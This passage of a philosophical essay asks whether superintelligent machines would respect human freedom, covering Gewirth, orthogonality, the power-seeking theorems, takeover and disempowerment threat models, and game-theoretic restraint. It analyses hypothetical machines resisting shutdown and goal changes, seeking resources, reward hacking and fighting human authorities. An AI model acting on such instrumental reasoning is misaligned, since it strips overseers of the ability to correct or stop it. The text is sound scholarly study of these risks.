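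The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre made a different objection, that people can claim rights only where a society already has rules for doing so. If he were right, a machine that shared no rules with anyone would have another reason to reject step 4. But Gewirth has a good answer, which is that slaves claimed a right to freedom against masters who recognised no such right. *If You Can Understand This Essay, Then You Have Moral Rights* is by a philosopher who once found MacIntyre's objections convincing but later decided they missed what Gewirth was defending.

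A machine that accepted step 4 could still resist the last step. Suppose it claims that, from the standpoint of its own needs, people ought to leave it alone. To be consistent, it must then accept that, from the standpoint of their needs, it ought to leave them alone. But it can accept this and go on acting from its own standpoint. Korsgaard tried to rule this out by arguing that reasons are public.

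A machine might also doubt that humans are agents. Gewirth defines agents as beings who control their behaviour by unforced choice, with knowledge of the relevant circumstances. He thinks all normal humans qualify, but a machine that could predict our choices days in advance, and knew how little we understood about their effects, might apply a stricter standard. Kornai lists this among the main difficulties for his own proposal. Humans have often failed to treat one another as agents with rights, so he asks why a machine should be sure to recognise us as agents.

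### What a proof would achieve

Kornai hopes to turn Gewirth's argument into a theorem that applies to every machine. Nobody, not even a superintelligence, can use a ruler and compass to construct a square with exactly the same area as a given circle. If morality followed from agency with the same certainty, we could rely on a machine's morality without knowing anything else about its goals.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, wrote out Gewirth's argument in a formal language and checked it with Isabelle, a program that tests whether each line of a proof follows from the lines before it. Because Gewirth argues in the first person, they used a logic designed for words such as "I", in which a sentence is valid if it is true whoever says it. After repairing some minor faults, they reconstructed the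 argument as logically valid.

Now that Gewirth's argument has passed a proof checker, critics can no longer dismiss it as a simple muddle. But the check doesn't show whether an agent has to accept the premises and definitions. Anyone who thinks that needing freedom is different from having a right to it will reject whatever premise connects them. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller say they did not set out to defend Gewirth's theory against rival theories. *Safety without alignment* (2023) treats his principle as binding on any artificial general intelligence if we accept the argument, and describes much of its own proposal as a research plan.

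A machine that contradicts itself by imprisoning someone may still succeed in imprisoning her, unlike a machine that tries to square the circle, which will always fail. Kornai admits that the penalty for contradiction is fairly mild, and that people live with contradictions all the time.

Gewirth's argument is also limited because it concludes only that every rational agent must *hold* that all agents have these rights, not that they have them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges this but says it makes no practical difference, because nobody could have a better reason to follow a principle. That may be true of a person who wants to be reasonable. A machine built only to get a high score will avoid contradictions that lower its score, such as concluding that the generator is both on and off, but it has no similar reason to avoid the contradiction Gewirth describes.

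### Why be an agent?

Korsgaard and Gewirth both try to derive moral requirements from what it is to be an agent. Philosophers call this approach constitutivism and often explain it with games. For example, anyone playing chess has to accept that rooks can't move diagonally, because someone who moves them that way isn't playing chess.

Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, objects that Korsgaard's argument doesn't explain why anyone should be an agent. He imagines a "shmagent", which is as similar to an agent as possible but lacks whatever feature makes agents subject to the requirements. If Korsgaard tells it that it isn't really acting, it can reply that it is happy to keep doing what it does instead. We would need a further reason for it to be an agent, and that reason can't come from agency.

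Many constitutivists answer that agency isn't optional the way chess is. Someone who asks for a reason to be an agent is already weighing what to do, and only agents do that. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) defends constitutivism on other grounds, concluding that philosophers have considerably overestimated the objection because both sides misunderstood where the authority of agency's requirements comes from. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* replies more simply that being an agent can give you reasons to act even if you had no reason to be an agent. For example, a parent has reasons to feed her child even if she had no reason to become a parent.

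These replies have some force against a human sceptic, who can't stop deliberating and will go on being an agent whatever she concludes. They do less to settle what a machine would be like. A machine could plan a kidnapping without asking why it should be an agent, or asking for reasons at all. At least at first, its engineers and training determine what kind of thing it is, and they could produce a shmagent by accident.

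Whether reason alone requires respect for autonomy therefore depends on what "agent" means. If an agent is anything that picks effective means to its goals, a superintelligent machine will almost certainly be one, but so is the coherent Caligula. If an agent must also treat other people's reasons as reasons, it will respect those people, but a machine could be extremely capable without being an agent in this sense.

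### Knowing what is right without caring

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act. Believing that a glass contains water will lead you to reach for it only if you also want a drink. On this view, a machine could learn every moral truth and act on none of them if it had no desire to do what is right.

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers compared what Hume's and Kant's views would mean for superintelligent machines. He imagined AIs designing better AIs, which design better ones in turn. If Kant was right that full rationality brings morality, and if rationality rises with intelligence, the machines' morality should grow rapidly along with their intelligence. Later machines might reject as irrational the values their designers gave them. That would make them harder to control, though their new values might be better than ours.

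Chalmers doubts that greater intelligence would be enough to make an AI respect autonomy, because intelligence might rise without the kind of rationality Kant had in mind, especially if that kind already has morality built into it. He leans towards Hume but says he can't be certain, and he notes that nobody has shown that every AI would keep its goals separate from its reasoning in the way Hume's view suggests.

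A 2015 essay on the Oxford University Press blog adds that even if all rational agents with conscious goals and plans did converge on the same values, a narrow-minded machine could be superb at getting its way without having that kind of mind.

Strong moral internalism is the view that if you sincerely judge that you ought to do something, you are necessarily motivated to do it. Externalists think the motivation has to come from something else, such as sympathy or a wish to be good. Moral realism is the view that there are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks of them.

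In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung (2024) discusses an argument he credits to Häggström that combines these views. If there are objective moral truths and we can know them, a superintelligence would know them. If internalism is also true, it would be motivated to act on them, and so it would act morally.

Each premise has respectable support. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, and 45% towards externalism. If realism and internalism were independent, about 27% would accept or lean towards both. Dung thinks that realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the real share is probably lower.

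Many internalists also hold a weaker view, that a moral judgement motivates someone only if she is psychologically normal or practically rational. A machine might be neither. Even when the judgement does motivate, a stronger desire can outweigh it, as when someone breaks a promise and feels bad about it.

Dung's main reply applies even to the strongest internalism. A professor of ethics might give excellent moral advice and feel no inclination to follow any of it. Strong internalists don't usually deny that such a person could exist, but they say he isn't making a genuine moral judgement when he calls cruelty wrong, perhaps because he is only reporting what other people call wrong. Similarly, if a machine said that killing was wrong and then killed everyone, internalism would imply only that its statement wasn't a genuine moral judgement.

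This seems right, and it exposes a weakness in the argument from realism. If genuine moral knowledge requires motivation, a machine without that motivation lacks the knowledge, however intelligent it is in other ways. A defender could insist that a true superintelligence wouldn't lack moral knowledge. But a machine could still predict what people would do and build weapons without it.

A more practical argument for expecting intelligence and morality to go together draws on human cases. Dung reports the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported the Nazis, though Werner Heisenberg was a striking partial exception. The philosopher Peter Railton cites evidence about psychopaths and suggests that learning to notice what matters morally may be closely linked to learning to notice what matters in general. If so, engineers might be unable to remove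 an AI's moral sensitivity without damaging its ability to notice other things that matter.

Dung answers that being good at moral reasoning is different from wanting to act on it. This is correct but doesn't fully answer Railton, who claims only that the two may tend to develop together. A system that learns its motives and skills through the same training could become sensitive to other people in both. But con artists also need to be very sensitive to other people, so a system could develop this sensitivity without wanting to treat them well.

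Dung's evidence that goals and skills are separate in machines comes from reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trying to earn reward. Engineers can train a system to collect almost any reward very well, including pointless ones. Some game-playing systems have learned to circle endlessly, picking up points, instead of finishing the game. Dung infers that the reward fixes the system's final goal and training supplies the skill. The coin experiment casts doubt on the claim about goals, because a system can learn some other goal that earns the same reward. Dung also leaves open whether every reward that works for a video game could train a system to handle the full range of real-world problems.

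### Learning a complicated goal

Petersen argues from intelligence to morality in a more unusual way. He begins with the difficulty of saying what a goal means. If a machine's goal is to make paperclips, do staples count? Does a paperclip count if it is too small to hold paper, or if nobody is left alive to use it? He argues that since programmers can't settle all such questions in advance, the machine will have to learn what its final goal is.

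Hume's view seems to make it impossible for a machine to learn a new final goal. If the machine changes its goal for a reason, then, as Häggström argued about paperclips, the old goal was never its final one. If it changes the goal for no reason, it hasn't learned anything. Petersen replies that people do learn what they really want, as Scrooge does when he comes to prefer good company to money. They do it by looking for coherence, adjusting their aims and beliefs until they fit together. Petersen thinks coherence is enough of a standard to reason with, but too formal to count as a goal itself.

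A coherent agent must be able to count on its future selves to share its plans. The philosopher Sharon Street imagines Hortense, who, like Parfit's man, is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. Hortense books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little money on the anaesthetic. She knows that on the day she will be horrified and cancel, so she considers hiring thugs to carry her there. Petersen thinks she seems more like two agents in conflict than one agent.

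A program can copy itself or change almost everything about itself, so there is little difference between its future self and a separate descendant. Petersen concludes that a machine would care about its successors because they carry on its goals. By the same reasoning, it would see itself as carrying on its designers' goals. A machine designed to make paperclips would ask what its designers wanted them for, and make useful ones. The designers' goals are also connected to everyone else's, so the machine would look for a plan that fits as many of them together as it can. Petersen thinks this is roughly what ethical reasoning is.

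The argument applies well to a machine whose designers tell it to maximise "intelligence", because the word is at least as vague as "paperclip". Such a machine might ask why they wanted more intelligence, and discover that they hoped to cure diseases and did not want anyone locked up. But Petersen makes an exception for simple goals that a machine wouldn't need to learn. If the designers replaced the word with a precise score, such as the amount of computing power the machine holds, he accepts that we could still be in serious trouble.

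The argument is weakest where it moves from knowing what one's makers wanted to wanting it too. A son may know why his parents sent him to law school and still become a drummer. He can do this without being incoherent, because he can treat their hopes as facts about them rather than as goals of his own. The machine has a reason to cooperate with successors that share its goal, but that doesn't give it a reason to adopt the goals of people who don't share its goal.

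Petersen roughly guesses that there is about a 30% chance that superintelligent machines will automatically be highly ethical, and he recommends great caution. Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, are less hopeful. They consider whether a machine might be kind because kindness serves its goals, because it has a lasting benevolent disposition, or because it values human welfare for its own sake. They judge each to be either insufficient or unlikely to arise unless designers arrange for it.

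### A moral machine that overrides people

Even a machine that discovered a moral truth and cared about it might not leave people free, because that truth might differ from the one Kant or Gewirth expected. The Cambridge philosophers Huw Price and Karina Vold consider this possibility in *Living with artificial intelligence*. They think we want machines to be ethically as well as cognitively superhuman for the sake of safety, and ask whether such machines would end up policing human values.

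Kornai worries that a machine might think it morally best to kill everyone except one family, like Noah's, and start again. Dung accepts that a morally adequate superintelligence might cause human extinction if extinction were morally good, though he adds that we probably ought not to resist in that case.

Less dramatic cases may be more likely. Utilitarians hold that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being overall. Gewirth objects that this makes people's rights depend on how far they serve society as a whole. A machine that concluded utilitarianism was true might ban motorcycles and choose everyone's diet, and people might live longer and happier lives as a result. John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian, defended liberty partly on the grounds that people usually know their own interests better than anyone who might interfere. But this argument would be a weak protection against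 a machine that knew people's interests better than they did.

Gewirth's principle protects freedom more directly, but it also requires agents to help others obtain well-being when they can't do so by their own efforts and the helper would give up relatively little. Gewirth counts addiction as a loss of freedom, so a machine that accepted the principle might take over a gambling addict's bank account to restore his control over his life. The machine would have to decide when helping him had turned into running his life, and Gewirth's argument doesn't settle exactly when that happens.

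Kant and Gewirth also disagree about what people may do to themselves. The philosopher Beyleveld explains that Kant's formula forbids a person to damage her own capacity to act unless this prevents equal or greater harm. Gewirth's principle allows her to, as long as she doesn't disproportionately harm other agents against their will. So a mountaineer who risks her life for the view may be acting wrongly by Kant's standard but within her rights by Gewirth's. But Kant didn't think others may force us to fulfil every duty we have to ourselves. A machine that learned only that the climb was wrong, and not that the decision was hers, might stop her by force.

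## Why many goals give an agent reasons to take power

Even without a mistaken moral theory, a machine may interfere with people because doing so helps it achieve another goal. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means, such as resources and survival. If the claim is true, we can predict part of a superintelligent machine's behaviour without knowing its final goals, and the prediction is worrying because people want many of the same things.

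### Means that suit almost any goal

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made an early case in 2008 that many goals give an agent reasons to take power. Bostrom reports that Omohundro expected all advanced AI systems to have certain "basic drives", tendencies that will be present unless someone counteracts them. Bostrom accepts the idea but objects to the word "drive" because it suggests an urge such as hunger. His example is that people file tax returns without having a drive to do so, because not filing would cause trouble that interferes with their other plans. A machine might likewise seek power because lacking it would interfere with its other goals.

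A machine whose final goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as it can has a reason to stay on, even if it places no value on its own existence, because it will calculate no more digits if someone switches it off. It also has a reason to stop anyone from changing its goal to calculating square roots, since it would then produce fewer digits of pi. It has a reason to improve itself, because a cleverer machine would find faster methods. Better technology would also help, as would more processors and the electricity to run them. A machine whose goal was to make paperclips or cure malaria would have nearly the same reasons.

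Bostrom allows exceptions. A machine might delete part of its goal if storing that part took too many resources given how little it was likely to matter. If it had a final goal about its goals, such as becoming a compassionate agent, it would have a reason to change itself. Intelligence may also be worth having only up to a point. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life, and then digests part of its brain, which it no longer needs. Similarly, if a machine computing digits of pi had reliable expert advisers, further study might reduce the number of digits it could compute.

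An agent can have a reason to gather more resources even when it already has many. Bostrom imagines a machine with no rivals that can build self-replicating spaceships. Once it had launched one successfully, it could keep expanding with little further effort, so even a slight use for the extra matter would be reason enough to take it. A machine that cared only about its home planet could still use distant resources to plan better and defend itself. But the reason to expand depends on the available technology and the absence of competitors. A machine that arrived after others had claimed everything within reach might have no opportunity to expand.

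### When the means are the goal

The pi machine produces no digits while it is redesigning itself, so at some point it should stop improving itself and calculate. A machine whose final goal is its own intelligence never reaches that point, because it has no other work to do. It would also never trade away part of its brain, as the sea squirt does, because intelligence is the only thing it values.

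Survival is almost part of the goal of being intelligent, because a machine that is off can't solve anything. A machine whose goal is for there to be as much intelligence as possible, anywhere, might accept being replaced by a more intelligent successor, but one whose goal is to be intelligent itself has a reason to resist even that.

For an AI built only to be intelligent, computing power may be the goal itself or a means very close to it. It was the goal itself for the invented machine that scored log2(1 + c) for holding c units of computing power. A machine whose goal was skill would want computing power because it helps the machine think. For a while, such a machine might gain more from better methods than from more hardware. But better methods also make each processor more useful, so they don't obviously reduce its reason to acquire more processors.

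As long as more computing power raises its score, such a machine has a reason to take more. Bostrom explains why a ceiling on the score may not remove that reason. Suppose a machine's goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips, and it has made them. It might have miscounted, so it could use extra resources to check, and then to check again. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but if checking has no downside and the machine has nothing better to do, it will keep checking and acquiring the means to check. A machine with a ceiling of 90 units might likewise take the last 10 to make sure that it had 90.

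A small penalty for using resources would stop the agent from checking further once the gain from checking fell below the penalty. But somebody would have to think of adding the penalty and set it high enough, since trying to make an AI intelligent doesn't by itself involve adding one.

### The power-seeking theorem

Omohundro and Bostrom argue in words, so it is hard to tell how many goals they mean by "almost any". *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a version of the claim for a standard mathematical model of decisions. The model has a finite number of states. In each state the agent chooses an action, which determines the next state, perhaps with some randomness. A reward function gives every state a number, and a policy is optimal if no other policy collects more reward.

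A robot stands at a fork. If it goes left, it reaches a switch that turns it off permanently. If it goes right, it enters a hall with three rooms and can walk into any one of them, but must then stay there. We don't know what the robot wants, so we draw a reward for each of the four end states independently from the same continuous distribution, which makes ties practically impossible. Each end state is equally likely to have the highest reward, and three of the four are to the right. A robot that cares only about where it ends up, and always makes the best choice, will therefore avoid the switch three times in four, even though it has no fear of being turned off.

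The theorem holds even if rewards aren't drawn at random. Suppose the reward is 3 for being off and 2, 1 and 0 for the rooms, so the robot switches itself off. There are 24 ways to shuffle these rewards among the four end states. Being off gets the 3 in 6 of them, and the robot goes right in the other 18. Turner and colleagues prove that in environments with this kind of symmetry, at least as many shuffles favour the larger set of end states as favour the smaller one, whatever rewards we start with.

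Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, raised the figure to at least three-quarters for a case much like the robot's, with one shutdown state and three others in which the agent can stay. The tendency gets stronger as the number of alternatives grows. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who stays alive can reach thousands of end states, while one who walks into a ghost can reach only "game over". Turner and Tadepalli suggest that perhaps one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

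Turner and colleagues also give a formula for an agent's power in a state s:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent values a reward γ times as much if it comes one step later. V*(s, γ) is the total reward an optimal agent can expect to collect starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent is already there and can't affect it. E is the average over all the reward functions the agent might have, and the fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

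If the rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a robot that is off has a power of 0.5, the average of a single draw. In the hall its power is 0.75, the average of the best of three draws. Empowerment measures how much an agent can determine, whereas this formula measures how well the agent could do on average across different goals.

More power isn't always useful to an agent that knows what it wants. Turner and colleagues prove this with an example that can be pictured as a choice between two roads. One road goes directly to two villages. The other takes a longer route to a junction, from which a driver can reach the same two villages and a third. The junction gives more power on their measure, 0.75 against 0.67, but the road to it is the best choice only one time in three. A driver who prefers either of the first two villages should go straight there, because going through the junction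 takes longer.

### Optimal agents and trained ones

The theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its world and always acts optimally, and "most" means most shuffles of the rewards, with each counted equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that agents often see only part of their surroundings and that trained systems are rarely optimal. They expect the main conclusions to carry over, but say their results do not prove that superintelligent machines will seek power. They also note that designers usually try to choose good rewards, so some shuffles are more likely than others in practice.

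An agent that isn't optimal can use only the power it knows about. In another of their examples, the agent can enter one of two regions. The first has two end states that are easy to reach. The second has three, but two of these can be reached only by taking one particular action out of an enormous number, like opening a safe with a very long combination. An optimal agent has more power in the second region, but an agent that hasn't discovered the combinations can reach only one end state there, so it has more power in the first. As it learns, it may come to prefer the second region, and an agent that seemed content with little power might start to seek more.

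*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) states its broader result in its title. "Retargetable" means roughly that someone could redirect the decision-maker towards different outcomes by changing its settings. An agent doesn't have to be perfect to have this property. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, cites this work along with a later paper by Krakovna and Kramar on trained agents. He thinks such theorems are valuable but still rest on specific assumptions, in particular that the agent maximises a sum of rewards collected step by step, or that its training rewarded it for doing so. How AI agents behave when they have a chance to gain power is a separate question that experiments have to settle.

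### What random goals can tell us

Tarsney asks how much of the convergence claim holds without those assumptions. He imagines a "random agent", which maximises expected utility but whose preferences we know nothing about, so we treat it as equally likely to prefer any outcome. He then defines power as the range of chances an agent can bring about.

Suppose there are three possible futures. In a weak position, each has at least a 20% chance whatever the agent does, so the agent can raise its favourite to 60%. In a strong position, each has at least a 10% chance, so the agent can raise its favourite to 80%. The strong position is better whichever future the agent prefers, and Tarsney proves that a random agent will almost certainly choose a position that has this advantage.

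He adds that the agent will take risks to reach the strong position. If it values the three futures at 1, 0.5 and 0, the weak position is worth 0.70 to it and the strong one 0.85. It would therefore accept up to about a 17% chance of its worst future if it would otherwise get the strong position.

The result is weaker when the stronger position only adds some possibilities and takes none away. A random agent is then more likely than not to choose the stronger position, but it might not, because some agents will have no use for the added possibilities.

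Tarsney accepts that real choices rarely look like this, because nearly every action closes off something. Buying a steelworks and buying a newspaper would each give a machine options that the other wouldn't. He proves that no notion of power can rank all such choices unless we know something about what the agent wants. But he argues that the prediction becomes more useful for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. That seems plausible, since an agent that could bring about almost any outcome would have little to gain from the newspaper.

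Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also begins with random desires and finds that an agent with such desires will tend to leave less to chance and to preserve its desires. These biases make some choices more likely but don't guarantee any of them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, reports that Gallow also finds a tendency to keep options open. Thorstad doubts that this tendency would lead a machine to disempower people, because doing so would leave it with fewer agents to interact with, which might close off options.

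This is a fair objection to concluding that a machine will take over the world just because it keeps its options open. It is less reassuring for the people affected, because whether a machine gains more from leaving others free or from confining them depends on the details, as in the example of the two agents and the door.

Gallow also warns against making the claim true by definition. If "power" just means the ability to get what you want without giving anything up, then every agent benefits from having it. Tarsney grants that his proofs are elementary, but replies that they also show that agents will sometimes make sacrifices or take risks for power. I think most readers would agree that both are right about different claims, since power in general is useful to nearly everyone, but this alone doesn't show which particular things a machine will try to take.

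### How far an agent would go

Thorstad thinks most of the argument's difficulty is hidden in the step from saying that power would be useful to an agent to saying that the agent will pursue it. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Hardly anyone seeks control of the whole world, and most people would find the job unappealing. Anyone who argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity has to show that machines would pursue power to that extreme.

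Svarc makes a similar point in *Defending Alignment*. A father needs some money and influence to look after his children, but it doesn't follow that more power is always in his interest, however much he already has. Svarc adds that very capable machines might have many goals at once, such as deference to people or a dislike of violent conflict.

Thorstad also objects to the theorem itself. Suppose the designers of the robot at the fork replace the switch with a place he calls Dreamland, where the robot can move freely among many harmless states, such as counting different sheep, but can never leave. With nine such states to the left and three rooms to the right, the best end state lies in Dreamland nine times in twelve. If the theorem predicts what machines will do, designers could keep them harmless by adding more of these states. If a sensible machine would treat the nine states as much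 the same, then counting states is not a good guide to its choices, and the original result about the switch is also in doubt.

The same problem arose in deciding whether to count three parallel roads as one option or three. A defender of the theorem can rightly say that the states of a real environment aren't padding, since a machine that stays on really can do many different things. But showing this takes knowledge of the machine and its surroundings, and the theorem was attractive because it seemed to require so little of that knowledge.

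Thorstad also objects that a shuffled set of values may not be one the agent could easily have had. He values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. His upbringing didn't assign his values by shuffling them, and training doesn't assign a machine's values that way either. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection when they say that designers try to choose good rewards, but they add that it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. The theorem is therefore a reason for caution when we know nothing about a machine's goals, and a weaker one as we learn more.

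Southan, Ward and Semler challenge a different part of the list in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*. They deny that a rational agent must preserve its goals. Suppose a machine wants paperclips on Monday and drops that goal on Tuesday. On Monday it did everything it could to make paperclips, and on Tuesday it isn't neglecting any goal it still has, so it is hard to name a moment when it reasoned badly about means and ends.

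A defender can reply that if the machine foresees the change on Monday, it can also foresee that this will mean fewer paperclips, and can take precautions while it still cares. This reply works well for changes that a machine foresees and can easily prevent, but it doesn't show that a machine that simply drops its goal has made a mistake. So a machine built to pursue intelligence might stop pursuing it without becoming less capable. That would help other beings only if its next goal were better for them. The timing argument gives no reason to expect a better goal, and it doesn't affect the machine's reasons for wanting resources in the meantime.

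### An objective that nobody drew at random

Neither the theorem nor the doubts about random goals settle what a machine built only to be intelligent would do, because its goal isn't chosen at random. We know what that goal is supposed to be, so we can ask directly which actions would achieve it.

Suppose the machine that scores log2(1 + c), where c is its computing power, faces the robot's fork. The switch leaves it with no computing power, and the three rooms contain 50, 90 and 100 units. It would score the switch 0 and the rooms 5.67, 6.51 and 6.66, so it always goes right and takes the room with 100 units. The three-in-four figure doesn't apply to this machine, because shuffling the scores among the outcomes describes machines with other goals.

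The direct argument also avoids a gap that Sharadin finds in Bostrom's version. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that anyone who says power promotes an agent's goals must explain what it means to promote a goal. Buying a lottery ticket slightly raises your chance of becoming rich, for example, but people may disagree about whether it promotes that goal in any sense that gives you a reason to buy one. If a machine's goal is to hold computing power, acquiring a processor is already part of achieving that goal, so the direct argument doesn't depend on such an explanation.

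Thorstad and Svarc's most persuasive examples are less reassuring about a machine that pursues only intelligence. The man who won't rob the bank and the father who has enough both hold back because they care about something else. The machine, by description, would have nothing else to care about. It might hold back because taking more was risky or required too many resources, but not because it was unfair. Thorstad also expects a superintelligent machine to learn from imperfect training data that disempowering humanity would be wrong. A machine built only to be intelligent might well learn this, but its objective would give it no reason to act on it.

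This argument also assumes that the machine really pursues the score and that more resources keep raising the score enough to be worth acquiring. Training might instead produce a system with several goals, some of them considerate, and Svarc's hopes would then be reasonable. But the considerate goals would be protecting people, so the machine would not be an example of intelligence alone leading to respect.

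### From a machine's power to other people's freedom

A machine could become very powerful without making anyone less free. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales distinguishes power to do things from power over others. A researcher who cures cancer may grow rich and gain power to do many things, and her patients gain power too, because they are healthier. Even power over others needn't harm them. A good basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their benefit.

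The convergence thesis is about power to do things. Bales therefore rejects the quick argument that if machines gain power, people must lose it. He describes three kinds of loss that would need separate arguments. Domination is illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation takes away their ability to build decent lives, for instance by depriving them of food, shelter or company. Disenfranchisement means that humanity no longer influences the shape of civilisation. The legal power that Nora's husband has over her in Ibsen's play resembles domination, while incapacitation is mainly a loss of option freedom.

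How a machine gets its resources partly determines whether people lose out when it gains. A machine that invents a better way of mining may make more metal available to everyone, but if the easily reached metal is limited, whatever the machine takes is no longer available to others. A machine with a modest goal, such as giving advice on a single share trade within the next minute, would rarely need enough resources to matter. Bales thinks the danger is greatest when goals cover long periods and large scales and the machine tries to achieve them as fully as possible. Raising an intelligence score that has no upper limit is a goal of this kind. He considers the case for expecting such goals in real systems speculative, and he guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably.

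Machines might also seek power over people, to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. Bales observes that this requires abilities within a certain range, because a weak machine couldn't control people, and a sufficiently strong one might gain nothing from their work and face no threat from them. Even within that range, trade might serve the machine better than force, depending on what people can offer or withhold. A machine above the range might not try to control people, but it could still take the land and electricity they depend on.

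Bales also imagines people keeping most of the Earth's resources while machines use the rest of the galaxy. This resembles Schmidhuber's picture of AIs leaving for the sunlight in space. People would have no say over most of civilisation, but they could still run their own lives. Bales leaves open whether this would count as disempowerment, and many people might consider it a good arrangement.

Control of the machine would be harder to divide than processors. People who are free to act can switch it off or build a rival, and Bales lists both as reasons a machine might seek power over them. Even if there are enough processors for everyone, a machine that aims to keep improving has a reason to take away people's freedom to do either.

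## When it pays an agent to leave others free

A machine that has a reason to take away people's freedom may have a stronger reason not to. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, mention cleaner fish, which swim into the mouths of larger predators and eat the debris there. A predator could swallow its cleaner at any moment, but it gains more from clean teeth. If people were as useful to a superintelligent machine, it might leave them alone indefinitely, even if it didn't care about them.

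### Dealing with the same party again

Game theorists study this kind of restraint with the prisoner's dilemma. Two parties each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, each party scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, so two clever and selfish agents end up with 1 point each when they could have had 3.

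This can change if they meet repeatedly. Suppose each party cooperates until the other defects, and then never cooperates again. The discount factor, δ, is how much a point in the next round is worth now. It is lower if an agent is impatient or thinks the dealings may soon end. Cooperating in every round is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. Defecting earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

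δ ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5.

An agent with a δ of 0.8 gets 15 by cooperating and 9 by defecting. With a δ of 0.4, it gets 5 by cooperating and about 5.67 by defecting.

This is a good argument, and intelligence strengthens it in one respect, because a better planner is less likely to overlook what it will lose later. The argument holds even if the agents dislike each other and share no values, but only if they are unsure when their dealings will end. If both know which round is the last, neither has anything to lose by defecting in it. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

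But the cooperation lasts only because each party can withdraw it. If the stronger party can force the weaker one to keep cooperating, it gets 5 points in every round instead of 3. With a δ of 0.8, exploiting the weaker party is worth 25 and cooperating is worth 15. Greater patience doesn't reverse this, because exploitation yields more points in every round.

The weaker party can also lose its protection while it is still able to refuse. Let x be what the stronger party gets in each round after the weaker one stops cooperating. The threshold for δ is then 2/(5 − x). If the stronger party learns to manage better alone and x rises from 1 to 2.5, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Once x reaches 3, the threat no longer works on anyone who discounts the future at all. The motor in the door example had this effect, because it made B's refusal to help harmless.

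*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) applies a similar comparison to an AI deciding whether to fight human authorities. If the AI expects to do worse by fighting, it cooperates as long as people trust it. Once it expects to do at least as well by fighting, conflict is the only equilibrium, the only pair of choices that neither side would want to change on its own. People then strike first if they can. The AI also has more reason to fight if it expects them to attack, so fear on either side could start a conflict that neither wanted.

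### Trade between unequals

Under the economic law of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, so the strong can gain from dealing with the weak. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of superintelligence, gives an example in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. Two countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, each want 30 hotdogs and 30 buns. Freedonia needs 6 hours of labour to make 10 hotdogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either. Both can save labour if Freedonia sends Sylvania 30 buns in exchange for 15 hotdogs. The last row below adds a case that isn't in his example, in which Freedonia takes the 15 hotdogs and sends nothing back.

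| Arrangement | Freedonia's labour | Sylvania's labour |
|---|---|---|
| No contact | 26 hours | 50 hours |
| Trade | 25 hours | 45 hours |
| Freedonia takes 15 hotdogs | 17 hours | 65 hours |

Trade saves Freedonia one hour, while robbery saves it nine. A selfish Freedonia will therefore prefer robbing Sylvania unless doing so takes at least eight hours of effort. The law of comparative advantage shows only that trade can be better than no contact. Yudkowsky makes the same point about Europeans in the Americas, who could gain more by taking the inhabitants' land than by trading with them.

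He adds that the law assumes the workers will go on existing. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work no longer always paid for their hay, and many were sent to glue factories. People could face a similar problem even if nobody robbed them. In the model in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), automation first raises wages and later lowers them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports Barnett's estimate of roughly a 33% chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a 67% chance within a century, though such long-range estimates are very uncertain. People could also live on rent or dividends instead of wages, but only if the machines respected their property.

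Yudkowsky also argues against the hope that machines will leave the Earth alone because space has so much more sunlight. He puts the Earth's share of the Sun's output at about 4.5 parts in 10 billion. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune would be $77, and Arnault won't give that to a stranger just because he is rich. To keep their sunlight through trade, people would have to use it to make something the machine valued more than whatever it could make with the same light. Yudkowsky thinks it would be rather odd if they could.

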